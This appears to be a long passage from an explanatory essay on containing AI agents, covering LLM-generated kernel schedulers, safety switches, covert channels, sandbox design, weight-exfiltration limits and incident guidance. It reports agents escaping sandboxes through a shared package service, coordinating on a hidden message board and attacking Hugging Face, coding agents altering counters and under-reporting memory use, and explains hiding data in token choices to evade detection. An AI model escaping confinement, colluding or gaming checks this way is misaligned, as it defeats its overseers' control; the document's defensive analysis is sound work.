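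The verifier also rejects safe programs. Jia and colleagues found 72 changes in popular eBPF projects that developers had made only to satisfy it. In 27 of them, developers split or simplified a program that was too complex for the verifier to analyse. One system that in principle needed two programs ended up with seven. Jia and colleagues searched specifically for such changes, so the count doesn't show how often the verifier rejects safe programs. But these rejections matter for generated code, because a model may respond by removing useful logic until the program passes.

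Rex, an alternative to eBPF, requires developers to write extensions in the safe part of Rust, whose compiler enforces many of the same properties as the eBPF verifier. Rex uses timers to stop programs that run too long, then releases any locks they hold. This design removes the verifier from the trusted computing base but adds the Rust compiler, which is a larger program. Rex follows eBPF's safety model, so it also doesn't protect against a hostile author or an unfair scheduler.

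### Generating whole schedulers

In *Towards Agentic OS*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) first gave Claude Code full permissions and asked it to write a simple first-come, first-served scheduler. Only one of three attempts worked. The successful attempt took 33 minutes and cost $6, whereas an expert typically needs five minutes. Its scheduler performed worse than the default on some workloads. The agent also needed administrator rights and could have crashed the machine during testing.

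Zheng and colleagues' system, SchedCP, gives the agent tools instead of those rights. After the eBPF verifier accepts a scheduler, SchedCP checks the code for starvation and unfairness, then runs it in a small virtual machine. SchedCP issues a signed deployment token only if the scheduler passes, and it reverts the change if performance drops. These checks address the right problem, but Zheng and colleagues don't report how many unfair schedulers they caught.

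With SchedCP, the agent compiled the Linux kernel 1.79 times as fast as with the default scheduler. It did this by choosing and configuring schedulers that people had already written. The gain from new code was smaller. For a set of batch jobs, each with 39 short tasks and one long one, the agent wrote a scheduler that started the longest task first, which cut average latency by 20 per cent. Generating a scheduler now took 2.5 minutes.

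Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *MorphSched*, generate a new scheduler for each combination of machine, main program and competing background work. A model given only the target of making the main program faster may find that starving everything else is the easiest way. MorphSched therefore measures both kinds of work under the default scheduler and accepts a new one only if it meets two conditions:

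main program's delay ≤ α × its delay under the default

background work done ≥ ρ × background work under the default

Here α is the required improvement and ρ is the share of background work that must be preserved. In one case, requests to the Redis database became 22.8 per cent faster at the 99th percentile, while the background work kept 89.2 per cent of its speed.

The generated schedulers improved the main measure in all 120 combinations, by 26.5 per cent on average and 87.3 per cent at most, though average delay sometimes got worse even as the slowest requests became faster. Reaching the target took several attempts. Of 69 attempts in a selection of cases, 12 failed to compile or pass the verifier, 33 ran but missed the target, and 24 met it.

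Each test had one main program and one kind of background work, so the results are weak evidence about a busy server with many kinds. The second condition protects only the work that someone measured. If the shop's backups weren't running during the test, a scheduler could pass and still starve them later. Zhang and colleagues say that their checks are not a formal proof and that production use would need longer testing and more safeguards.

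### Restricting what the model may choose

In *VULCAN* (Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues, 2027), a model writes only the small function at the centre of a decision. Many such decisions involve ranking candidates or calculating a single number. For example, a cache, which keeps copies of data in fast storage, has to discard something when it is full. The generated function scores each item, and trusted code discards the item with the lowest score. The function keeps no memory between calls, but it can use prewritten code that tracks averages and percentiles.

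The model writes this function in a restricted language called Anvil, which has no direct memory access, recursion or unlimited loops. Any valid Anvil program therefore always ends and can't corrupt or leak memory, provided the outside functions it calls have the same properties.

Dwivedula and colleagues first gave the model more freedom, asking a coding agent ten times to improve a cache simulator. Four of the results changed counters that they should only have read, and one contained a memory bug that no test triggered. In a separate search, the best-scoring design under-reported its memory use, so the simulator let it store more than the cache could hold, an error that testing alone would have rewarded.

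A much more restricted setup let the model choose only among eight items picked out by a standard rule. This produced no safety failures, but the best result was almost identical to the standard rule's. That result reduced misses by 0.05 to 7.76 per cent compared with discarding the oldest item first, while the unrestricted agent's best design improved on the same baseline by 0.2 to 23 per cent.

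Vulcan did well with an intermediate amount of freedom. In a test of choosing when to run a job on cheap cloud machines that the provider can take back at any time, it saved 4.9 times as much money as the best hand-written method and 1.7 times as much as an unrestricted search with the same budget. When the job could also move between regions, Vulcan saved about 7 per cent less than the unrestricted search. For caches, it beat all nine established methods in only two of 32 cases, but ranked in the top three in 13.

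The cache functions were also slow, taking on average 13.4 times as long to simulate as discarding the oldest item, so a function that is guaranteed to end isn't necessarily fast. A function could also do harm by ranking items badly. In a cache, a bad ranking slows the machine because it has to fetch discarded data again. In a scheduler, a function that always gave the stock report the lowest score could keep it from running, so the trusted code would have to guarantee every process a minimum share of processor time. Dwivedula and colleagues describe processor scheduling as a suitable use but didn't test it.

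*AKTS* (Khodabandehlou and Alizadeh, 2026) allows the model even less. An engineer prepares a list of scheduling programs, and the kernel verifies each one when loading it. The model can only write a number, and the kernel runs the program at that position. Switching programs takes 920 nanoseconds. If the number matches no program, the kernel falls back to its default way of choosing a processor, as it did in all 60,217 calls in a test with an empty position. The fallback matters in practice because 16 of 48 answers from a small model, including "0.3", weren't valid numbers for the list.

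They tested switching between the two programs on the list, using a server that answered requests to a language model while running background jobs. One program favoured quick responses, and the other favoured background work.

| | Quick responses only | Background work only | Switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median wait for the first output in a burst | 225.8 ms | 358.0 ms | 229.0 ms |
| Requests served in a burst | 1,132 | 738 | 1,129 |
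| Background work completed, relative to the highest | 91% | 100% | 97% |

Switching between the two programs captured most of the benefit of both. However, no model chose when to switch. The switches were timed correctly using knowledge that a real system wouldn't have, so the results show the most that a selector could achieve with these two programs.

The table also gives a rough estimate of the harm from a bad selector. If it chose the wrong program during every burst, customers would wait 59 per cent longer and the server would handle 35 per cent fewer requests. Choosing wrongly in quiet periods would reduce background work by about 9 per cent. These estimates assume that frequent switching itself does no damage, which the experiment didn't test.

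### Switching while recovery is still possible

Linux can wait for a process to stall before it acts, because the delayed process can still run afterwards, but a robot can't undo a collision. Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture in the 1990s for machines whose failures can't be undone. It pairs an untrusted controller, which performs well but may fail, with a trusted one simple enough for engineers to analyse thoroughly. A switch gives control to the trusted controller before the machine reaches a state from which it can't recover.

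Let R be the set of states from which the trusted controller can always keep the machine safe. At each step, the switch receives the current state x and the action u that the untrusted controller proposes. It allows the action only if

every state the machine could reach before the next check ⊆ R

and otherwise lets the trusted controller act. If the machine starts in R, each allowed action leaves it in R, so the trusted controller can still take over at the next step.

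Suppose the shop's warehouse has a delivery robot whose learned controller decides how fast to drive. The trusted controller only brakes. If the robot is moving at speed v, can accelerate at a, brakes at b, and the switch checks it every Δ seconds, then the distance d to the wall must satisfy

d ≥ vΔ + ½aΔ² + (v + aΔ)² / 2b

The first two terms are the distance the robot covers before the next check if it accelerates as hard as it can. The last term is its braking distance after that. At 4 metres per second, with a = 1 m/s², b = 2 m/s² and a check every 0.1 seconds:

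0.4 + 0.005 + 4.1² / 4 ≈ 4.61 metres

If the wall is 4.70 metres away, the switch lets the learned controller continue. If the controller then accelerates fully, the robot is moving at 4.1 metres per second at the next check, with 4.295 metres left. Accelerating for another step and then braking to a stop would take 4.825 metres, so the switch applies the brakes. The robot stops 4.20 metres later, about 9 centimetres from the wall.

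A switch that checked only whether the robot could stop from its present position would have allowed one more step, and the robot would have crashed. The calculation also depends on the brakes. If a wet floor reduced braking to 1.5 m/s², the same robot would hit the wall at about 2 metres per second. The engineers have to use the weakest braking they expect, so the switch intervenes earlier and deliveries take longer.

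The switch checks the robot's speed and position, so it can be used without knowing how the learned controller works. AKTS's fallback checks only whether the model's answer is a valid number. In their 2026 tests, Khodabandehlou and Alizadeh improved the prompt until three small models always gave valid answers, but each model then gave the same answer under high and low load. The models were right in 20 of 40 cases, no better than chance, but the fallback never acted because every answer was in the correct format.

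A switch closer to Simplex would monitor how long customers' requests had waited and return to a trusted scheduler before the delay became unacceptable. Khodabandehlou and Alizadeh designed a guard inside the kernel that could reset the choice without waiting for the model, but they haven't built it. The models were small ones from 2024. A larger model might choose better but would also take longer to respond to a burst.

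### How much choice to allow

If every option in a set S is also in a larger set L, then

largest gain in S ≤ largest gain in L

largest harm in S ≤ largest harm in L

So a smaller set of choices allows a stronger bound on harm, but may exclude the best policy. In one of MorphSched's tests, a processor-heavy program competed with a kernel compilation. All five hand-written schedulers that Zhang and colleagues tried were slower than the Linux default, while the generated scheduler was about 10 per cent faster than the default. Choosing from a fixed list of those five and the default would have given no improvement.

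The inequalities describe the best option available, which a search may not find. Vulcan saved more money than the unrestricted search in the single-region test because its search didn't work on the surrounding code. SchedCP's biggest gain also came from existing schedulers. By starting with a small set, an operator therefore gives up less than the inequalities might suggest, and can enlarge the set when measurements show something is missing.

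The shop can also separate writing a scheduler from choosing one. A model could write candidates in advance, and an engineer could test them in a virtual machine running all the server's usual work, including backups. MorphSched's schedulers are only a few hundred lines long, so the engineer could read them too. Those that pass would go on a list like AKTS's. A simple rule based on the number of waiting requests could choose between them, since the small models did no better than chance.

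The payment machine should keep the default scheduler. The machine has too little work for a faster scheduler to matter, and running generated code in its kernel would make the shop's £10,000 limit depend on that code too.

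## Finding and narrowing the channels that remain

Programs that share a processor can use it to pass information, whichever scheduler the system uses. If one program computes heavily for a second and then idles for a second, another program can measure the change in its own speed and interpret it as a one followed by a zero. Rules about files and messages don't prevent this, because neither program has opened a file or sent a message.

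Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, listed this among several ways a borrowed program might leak the data it works on. The setting resembles the shop's. A customer gives private data to a service, a program that somebody else owns. The service may do its job badly, or it may pass the data to its owner. Bad work leaves evidence in the wrong answer the customer receives, but a leak usually leaves none. The confinement problem is to run any such program so that it can't pass information to anyone except its caller. Lampson doesn't require every program to keep working under these conditions.

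### Lampson's three kinds of channel

A storage channel is anything the program can change and an outsider can read, immediately or later. A file in the owner's folder is an obvious example, and a file lock is another. If the operating system refuses to open a file that another program has open, even a program with read-only access can signal one bit by holding the file open or leaving it closed.

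A legitimate channel is an output that belongs to the program's job, such as the bill for its work. Suppose the stranger who wrote the shop's receipt reader charges by the page, and the program reports how many pages it has read. If it can report any number from 1 to 1,024, each bill can carry log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits of information about the receipts. Lampson's remedy is to let the customer determine the bill, so the shop would count the pages itself and pay for that number. The author could refuse the job.

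A covert channel is an effect that nobody intended to carry information, such as the load on the processor. Shmatikov, in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, adds power consumption to the examples and explains that a timing channel carries information in when something happens, not in what happens. (Many later writers count storage channels as covert too.)

Under Lampson's strictest rule, a confined program must not keep any memory between calls or call any other program. This is impractical, because even opening a file means calling the operating system. A looser rule lets the program call others that are trusted or are confined themselves. The operating system then has to disguise covert effects, for instance by slowing the program down or adding pointless disk reads. This can take a lot of computing resources, so Lampson also suggests accepting a small leak and limiting its rate.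 Random noise slows a covert channel but doesn't close it, because a sender can encode the message to get through despite the noise.

Lampson doubted that there was any rigorous way to identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. Proving the kernel correct doesn't solve this. According to *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, a covert channel is typically a side effect of trusted software working properly.

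### Listing an agent's channels

The shop can still look for channels methodically, one sandbox at a time. It lists everything outside the sandbox that the program inside can change, either directly or by making a request, and notes who or what could observe each change. It then lists everything outside that can affect what the program reads, since hostile instructions can arrive through the same channels. Any service listed needs a list of its own, because the agent may be able to use that service's channels too. Finally, the shop removes each channel, restricts it, or accepts it and records roughly how much information it could carry in a day.

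| Channel | How information could cross | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Network destinations | A request to an approved service carries data out | Block by default; check the address, function and account |
| Name lookup | The name in the lookup request carries data | Use a trusted name server, or supply fixed addresses |
| Package and cache services | One run stores something that another run reads | Give each run a read-only copy and its own cache |
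| Shared files | A program leaves a file for another, or follows a link out of its folder | Use a private folder; resolve links before checking paths |
| Memory kept between runs | A saved secret or instruction returns later | Delete the sandbox after each run; check anything kept |
| Other agents | A message carries data or hostile instructions | Fix the message format; trust the message no more than its source |
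| Output that trusted software later executes | A settings file or script runs outside the sandbox | Block writes to such files; run generated code in a sandbox |
| People who read the output | Text reveals a secret or misleads someone | Fix the recipient; restrict or review the text |
| Physical devices | A camera, speaker or printer connects the program to a room | Attach only the devices the task needs |
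| Timing | An outsider measures delays or processor load | Use separate hardware; send results at fixed times |

Name lookup is an easily overlooked way for data to get out. Before contacting a website, a program normally sends the site's name to a name server, which may pass it on. Data placed in the name can therefore get out even if a firewall blocks the connection that follows. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends allowing lookups only through designated trusted servers. The refund agent needs so few destinations that the shop can supply their addresses in advance and block lookups altogether.

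NVIDIA is especially strict about configuration files, which may contain commands that run outside the sandbox. It would block an agent from editing them, even in its own workspace, and would not let the user approve an exception, so the user would have to make the change by hand. The shop faces a similar but smaller problem if it exports the agent's notes to a spreadsheet, because the spreadsheet program may treat some text as a formula. The export should mark the notes as plain text.

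Deleting the sandbox after each email removes the memory on the shop's server, but the customer's next email may quote the agent's previous reply and bring that text back. The shop should treat the quoted text as part of the customer's email, even though its own agent wrote it. Lasting memory is a bigger problem. Anthropic warns that a hostile instruction saved in an agent's memory or working files will load again each time the agent starts.

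The shop should start with the channels that can carry the most information. A single reply of 670 characters could carry more than 5,000 bits in its text. If the mailer sends each reply as soon as it is ready, and a customer can distinguish 16 different delays, the timing adds only log₂ 16 = 4 bits per reply, or 600 bits a day across 150 replies. Sending replies only on the hour would remove most of this, but there is little point in doing so while the agent can write freely.

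### What an approved destination allows

A list of approved network addresses can permit more than it appears to, because each address may offer many functions. In the Claude Cowork case described earlier, files could reach someone else's account because the network filter checked the address but not the account.

Anthropic now suggests thinking of an approved address as a capability grant that covers every function an agent can reach there. Its repaired proxy checks for the session's own token and blocks requests that would make the service fetch something from another address. NVIDIA similarly warns against letting one approval of an exception cover later uses.

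Anthropic put the proxy inside Cowork's virtual machine because only software there can identify a request as coming from a Cowork session. On the company's servers, the request looks like any other customer's. The drawback is that a program that gained full control of the virtual machine could presumably interfere with the proxy, which would be harder if the proxy ran outside.

The shop's agent has to contact the model supplier. Suppose the supplier's address offers text generation, file storage and public links to stored files. A rule that checks only the address lets the agent use all three, under any account whose key it can obtain. A better rule allows only text generation, and only under the shop's account. The proxy that adds the shop's key can enforce this by removing any other key from the request and refusing requests for file storage or public links.

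The supplier still receives the customer's data, but this rule prevents a third party from collecting it through the supplier's service. Checking the log afterwards would be a poor substitute, because the log would show only a successful, authorized request.

### When the instruction comes from the user

In the February 2026 exercise at Anthropic, login details leaked in 24 of 25 runs of a prompt that an employee had mistaken for a routine request from a colleague. The model offered almost no protection against this trick, but because every run used the same prompt, the result doesn't estimate how often such tricks work.

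Defences inside the model rely on detecting instructions that conflict with what the user wants. Here the user supplied the instruction, so there was no conflict to detect. Anthropic thinks a human contractor given the same script would have done the same thing.

The limits on files and network addresses that Anthropic recommends each prevent leaks that the other would allow. An agent that can't read login details can't upload them, even to an approved service. Blocking the outside address keeps the agent from sending other files there. The shop should use both limits. Then, if a member of staff pastes a stranger's "improved instructions" into the agent's settings, the agent will have no payment key to send and few places to send anything else.

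The exercise also created an unplanned channel. Someone posted the prompt in Anthropic's internal Slack for discussion, and a colleague pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. The team added a distinctive string to the thread so that they would notice if an agent picked it up. The shop could make the same mistake by copying a hostile email into the staff notes that its agent reads. It should keep such emails where no agent can read them.

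### Services that separate agents share

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how a shared service can undermine the separation between agents. Before the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, agents in OpenAI's internal tests could all reach a service for installing software packages. Agents that were supposed to be separate could use it to store messages for each other and to reach the internet.

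About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to an investigation by the research institute METR, reported in the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). If n agents can all read and write one store, the number of pairs that can communicate is

n(n − 1) / 2

A group of 1,200 agents contains 719,400 pairs. A list of each agent's privileges might show only that it could install packages. The connections between agents appear only when someone also lists what the package service does and who else uses it.

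Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least common mechanism addresses this danger. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry group, points out that the shared infrastructure had broader access than it needed. A package service has to download software and hand it out, but two separate programs could do these jobs. The first could download packages that staff have approved and save them to a read-only collection. Agents could then install from that collection through the second, which would have no internet access. OpenAI has since strengthened the isolation between its workloads and the services they use.

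Under this arrangement, an agent that needs an unapproved package has to wait for someone to add it. The arrangement also leaves a smaller channel. If a package installs faster after another agent has requested it, an agent can learn something about the other's work from the install time. Giving each sandbox its own copy of the packages would remove this timing difference but use more storage.

The shop's sandboxes have to share one refund counter, because separate counters would multiply the £5,000 daily limit. If the payment program refuses a £38 refund because the total is nearly used up, the agent learns something about other customers' refunds. The shop can limit the program to two answers, "paid" and "referred to staff", whatever the reason for a refusal. With one refund request for each of 150 emails, this channel carries at most 150 bits a day, so the shop can accept it in return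 for a reliable limit on losses.

### How long a leak would take

When a channel has to stay open, the shop can limit how much data passes through it. The time needed to send a set of data is

time = size / (compression × rate)

Suppose the customer file contains 50,000 records of 1 kB each, or 50 MB in total, and replies to customers are limited to a total of 100 kB a day. With 150 replies a day, this allows about 670 characters per reply, or roughly 110 words. The table compares the daily limit with a covert channel that carries one bit a second.

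| Data | Size | At 100 kB a day | At one bit a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer file | 50 MB | 500 days | About 12.7 years |
| Customer file, compressed fivefold | 10 MB | 100 days | About 2.5 years |
| 256-bit key | 32 bytes | Less than one reply | About four minutes |

A limit on outgoing data that delays the theft of the whole file for months does almost nothing to protect a key, because a key, like a single customer's address, can leave in one reply. Any limit low enough to protect the key would also make the agent useless, so the key has to stay out of the sandbox.

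The shop's limit on replies adds little to the restrictions on the refund agent itself. At 150 emails a day, the agent can read about 300 orders before the two-day review, which is about 300 kB of data if each order is 1 kB. The limit allows 200 kB of replies in that time, enough for all 300 orders if the agent compresses the data.

The limit would be more valuable if the fault were in the order service, which can read the whole file. If the reviewer recognizes a leak through replies and somebody stops it within two days, it could reveal 200 records, or 1,000 with compression, instead of all 50,000. If nobody noticed for 100 days, the whole file could leak with compression.

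The shop also has to count the text sent to the model supplier. If each request contains 5 kB of emails and order data, 150 requests send 750 kB a day. At that rate the whole customer file could reach the supplier in 67 days, or in about 13 with compression. If the supplier keeps this text, the channel is larger than all the replies together, though only the supplier can read it. The shop can reduce it by removing fields the agent doesn't need, such as the customer's telephone number.

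### Bandwidth limits for model weights

The same reasoning applies to a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, because they take up so much space. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (May 2025) announced preliminary limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. Unusually heavy outgoing traffic would alert the company to a possible theft and let it block the transfer. Anthropic described this control as experimental. It aimed to set the limits low enough that even a thief who had otherwise compromised its systems would find it very hard to take the weights before someone noticed. Setting the limits also required the company to find out where its data was going.

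Suppose a model's weights occupy 2 TB. Under a limit of 1 GB a day, copying them out would take 2,000 days, but copying out a 100 GB model would take only 100. A popular model also sends out a lot of legitimate text, so the company can't set the limit as low as it likes.

Greenblatt (2024), in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, argued that upload limits might still work for a company's best model. A company that expected this model to produce vastly more text than it was trained on would probably do better to spend more on training. Greenblatt therefore expected the text the model sends out to be roughly comparable in size to its weights. Stealing the weights would then take a large share of the capacity that ordinary customers use, and people might notice.

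Greenblatt, who claimed no expertise in security, guessed that there was a 25 per cent chance of making theft over the network practically impossible at a fairly low cost, and a 60 per cent chance that limits and compression would at least be a useful defence. Greenblatt later became somewhat less optimistic because companies had begun to use smaller models, though they don't usually send customers the long reasoning these models produce.

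Compression helps the defender here, unlike in the shop, where it helps a thief. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that ordinary text generally compresses much better than weights. A company can therefore compress its outgoing text and set a tighter limit on how much data leaves, without reducing service to users. If no more than 10 GB leaves, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB, whatever their method.

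Another approach is to check outgoing text for hidden data. A model chooses each token partly at random, so compromised software could hide data in those choices. Inference verification checks the text against what the approved model should have produced with the same random numbers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends combining this with a rule that every outgoing message must match an incoming request. The shop's mailer similarly accepts one reply for each order token.

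The check can't find everything. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) describes a method that operators can apply after every response without letting false alarms accumulate. On four models, it quickly detected simulated attackers who didn't know the random numbers, but some who did know them went undetected for 250 responses while hiding a few hundredths of a bit in each token. If those responses averaged 200 tokens and carried 0.03 bits per token, the hidden data would amount to

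250 × 200 × 0.03 = 1,500 bits

That is an insignificant part of a large model, but enough for five 256-bit keys.

Anthropic has since gone beyond limiting bandwidth. In February 2026, it said that the wider set of protections had proved feasible and that it had been improving them. According to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, in May 2026 the company doubted it could move its work to isolated networks within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would slow its work, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had also begun signing all internal traffic between its models and other systems, and had built a prototype that checks which weights produced an output. The public roadmap omits some security details and doesn't mention the bandwidth limits, so it doesn't show how well those limits work.

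### Whether limits on speech are access control

The reply telling a customer to ignore a burning smell from her heater would fit easily within the shop's 100 kB limit. Limiting how much an agent says can keep it from leaking a large secret, but not from using a short sentence to persuade someone to do something dangerous.

NVIDIA says in its security guidance that its sandbox controls don't address inaccurate or manipulated output, which it treats as the user's responsibility. This makes some sense for a programmer, who can test code before using it, but the shop's customer can't easily test a claim about her heater. Lampson also distinguished between a program that leaks information and one that does its job badly, and saw no general technical solution to the second problem short of certifying the program.

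An agent's authority covers everything it can bring about, including what it can get people to do for it. This is the reason for treating speech as a matter of access control. An access rule can limit whom the agent writes to, how often it writes and which messages it may send. Suppose the shop allows only 16 fixed replies. Each choice carries at most four bits, and someone can read all 16 replies before the agent sends any. The worst case is then that the most harmful reply goes to the wrong customer.

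The objection is that even one bit can do serious harm. If one of the 16 replies is "This product is safe to use", the agent could send it to the customer with the burning heater. Alfonseca and colleagues discuss a proposal to allow a superintelligence only yes-or-no answers, which has the same weakness. Counting bits measures how much of a secret a message could reveal, but not how much damage it could do, because a harmful answer can be short.

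*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes a design between fixed replies and unrestricted speech. A strong model answers questions with a limited number of bits, and a weaker model uses the answers to write the full text. The design is meant to protect the strong model's weights, but it would also stop that model from choosing the exact words people read. The strong model might still influence people by giving the weaker model false answers, and the weaker model could write something harmful on its own.

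Bit limits alone are therefore a poor defence against persuasion. A list of approved messages can be a good one if the people who check it understand how customers might use each message. Enforcing the list is ordinary access control, because a mechanism can do it without interpreting anything. That mechanism can't make the list suitable for every customer, and it doesn't help with free text.

The rule can also limit what a persuaded person can do. Suppose the agent refers an £800 claim to a member of staff with a convincing but false summary. The shop can require that person to read the customer's email and the order record before approving payment, and can cap how much any one employee may approve. These limits hold however persuasive the summary is. They don't help the customer with the heater, because the shop can't control whether she plugs it in.

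For product safety, the shop could use fixed messages that an expert has checked, none of which would tell a customer that a doubtful product is safe. One message could be "Please stop using the item and unplug it if you can do so safely. A member of staff will contact you." A filter on the customer's original email would send this message without involving the agent. Some customers would stop using safe products, and staff would have to answer more emails.

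## Testing the boundary and responding when it fails

The shop has now specified dozens of limits, such as one order per token, £200 per refund and no name lookups from the sandbox. A mistake in one settings file could leave any of them unenforced, and nobody would notice because customers would still get their refunds. Someone has to attempt the forbidden operations and check that the system refuses them.

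### What to test

The tester works on a copy of the system with invented customers and a nearly empty account. For each rule, the tester makes one request that the system should allow and one just outside the rule that it should refuse. If the refund limit is £200, for instance, a £200 refund on one £300 order should succeed and a £200.01 refund on another should fail. The allowed request matters because a payment program that had lost its connection to the bank would refuse everything and pass a test made up only of forbidden requests. The tester then checks the account balance, since a faulty program could report a refusal after sending the money.

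A short script inside the sandbox should make these requests without using the language model. The model might never attempt a forbidden refund, which would leave the payment program untested.

Tests with the real model come next, and they should include tasks that the agent has no permitted way to complete. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation before the July incident. OpenAI found that 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on their unauthorized message board came from those 198. Besides the usual cracked-kettle cases, the shop's tests might therefore include a customer who insists on £800 when the agent can pay only £200.

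To test the refund counter, the tester sets it to £4,000 and has ten sandboxes request £200 each in the same second. The payment program should pay exactly five, bringing the total to £5,000. The test account needs at least £2,000, enough to pay all ten requests, or a lack of money could hide a broken counter. The tester can use the same sandboxes to check whether text passes between customers, by putting a distinctive phrase in one customer's email and searching for it in the other sandboxes, their replies and every service they share. This search won't detect signals carried by timing.

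The agent's output also reaches software outside the sandbox, such as the mailer, the ledger and the reviewer's spreadsheet program. The tester gives each one harmless text that looks like a formula or a command, and checks that the program treats it as plain text.

The tester should also list everything a program in the sandbox can read. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had an agent explore a sandbox whose only outside connections were proxies to language models. The agent identified the organisation, inferred the operator's full name and worked out part of the cloud infrastructure. Some of the clues were in network settings and security certificates that nobody had thought of as secrets.

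The shop should automate these tests and run them after every change, including a library update or an extra copy of the agent. It makes sense to run them nightly too, because the model supplier may change its model when the shop has changed nothing. OpenAI is building automated tests that use its own models to continuously simulate attacks on its boundaries.

### What a clean result shows

Suppose the agent handles 300 test emails without a failure. If each run independently fails with probability p, the chance of 300 clean runs is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the upper limit on p at 95 per cent confidence:

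(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 1 per cent

If the true failure rate were above 1 per cent, fewer than one in 20 such tests would show no failures. A rate just below 1 per cent is still quite possible, and would mean about 100 failures in 10,000 runs. Dividing 3 by the number of failure-free runs is a simpler way to get nearly the same limit.

| Clean runs | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures still possible in 10,000 runs |
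|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

At 150 emails a day, 30,000 runs would equal 200 days of the shop's work. If one of the 300 runs fails, the upper limit rises to about 1.6 per cent. An engineer who fixes the fault can't count the other 299 runs as evidence about the repaired system, because they tested it before the fix.

These figures suit a model, whose behaviour varies from run to run. The payment program's check is ordinary code that should give the same answer every time, so making the £200.01 request 300 times is almost no more informative than making it once. It is more useful to vary the amount, order and timing of the requests.

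Test runs also have to resemble real ones. OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during its evaluation, and found the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's usual instructions and control software in place. A failure rate therefore applies to the model together with the software around it.

A per-attempt success rate can understate the risk when an attacker can keep trying. In the prompt-injection benchmark cited earlier, attack success rose from about 0.1 per cent on one attempt to 5 to 6 per cent over 100. But 100 independent attempts, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of success, would succeed at least once 9.5 per cent of the time, so the increase doesn't prove that adapting helped the attackers. Attackers who do learn from each refusal can eventually break through a boundary that passed its earlier tests, even if the system hasn't changed.

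Failures are even less independent when agents share discoveries. Suppose the shop handles 150 emails a day, one after another, with a separate agent for each, and each agent has a 0.1 per cent chance of finding a way past some limit. If the agents share nothing, the average is 0.15 failures a day. If the first agent to succeed can leave a note that every later agent uses, the average on the first day is about 11.

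OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox before July, but the agents got out through previously unknown flaws in the package service, which the sandbox let them reach. A clean test is good evidence about the operations the testers tried, but much weaker evidence about the rest. The shop therefore calculates its harm bound from the caps, not from the agent's measured failure rate.

### What the published guidance covers

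In October 2026, the US standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, a set of ten voluntary practices for developers who train or test highly capable agents. It advises developers to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently. It recommends that both people and AI systems test the controls, but that AI systems do so only where a test that went out of bounds couldn't harm critical systems.

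The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that break its operator's limits. They count an action caused by a prompt injection as instructed, so the definition excludes one of the most likely failures at the shop, a hostile email that misleads the refund agent. When an alert arrives, staff may not know whether an email or the model itself caused the problem, so they need one response plan for both.

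TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, criticizes the same exclusion. It also objects that the agencies' monitoring list covers the model, its surrounding software, the host and the network, but omits accounts and access tokens. Mitiga has a commercial interest in security monitoring, but the criticism applies to the shop because its agent acts almost entirely through tokens.

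Australian government guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*, followed in November. It covers tests of agents' hacking abilities, especially tests run with the model's safeguards reduced. It recommends working out beforehand how an agent could misuse its tools, issuing short-lived credentials that staff can revoke quickly, and rehearsing an emergency shutdown. It also warns against relying only on prompts or the model's own safeguards. The shop can use all of this advice, but the guidance explicitly excludes production systems, so following it wouldn't show that the refund agent is ready for customers.

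*The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, which AISI released in August 2025, classifies isolation by which tools the model may use, how well the sandbox protects the host, and what the sandbox can reach over the network. Judging these separately prevents the common mistake of assuming that strong host isolation, such as the shop's small virtual machine provides, makes up for a loose network rule. The toolkit's software supports ordinary containers for getting started, groups of containers for more complex environments, and full virtual machines for high-risk tests.

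In AISI's design, the testing program, Inspect, stays outside the sandbox and sends commands into it. This keeps control away from the agent, but Inspect still has to process whatever the sandbox sends back. AISI acknowledges that an agent might one day use injection attacks to try to reach Inspect's own code. METR and Apollo Research have adopted AISI's sandboxing tools, which suggests the tools are practical but doesn't show how well they resist attack.

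### A seven-layer score for sandboxes

A team comparing products might prefer a score. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion article by the chief executive of the software company Coder, recommends a scheme that rates a sandbox on seven layers: separation from the host, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control of actions, and logging. Each layer gets a strength score from 0 to 4. At 1, the program can ignore the restriction. At 2, separate software enforces it, and at 3, the kernel enforces it irreversibly. At 4, the protected resource isn't in the sandbox at all, or hardware separates it from the agent. A second score, from 0 to 3, measures how fine-grained the control is.

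The source is *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, published in March 2026 by GitHub user kajogo777, who founded Stakpak. It scores Stakpak's own product, Warden, and the announcement's example of combining sandboxes uses Warden to fill another product's gaps. Anyone can propose corrections to the scores, but kajogo777 has an interest in them.

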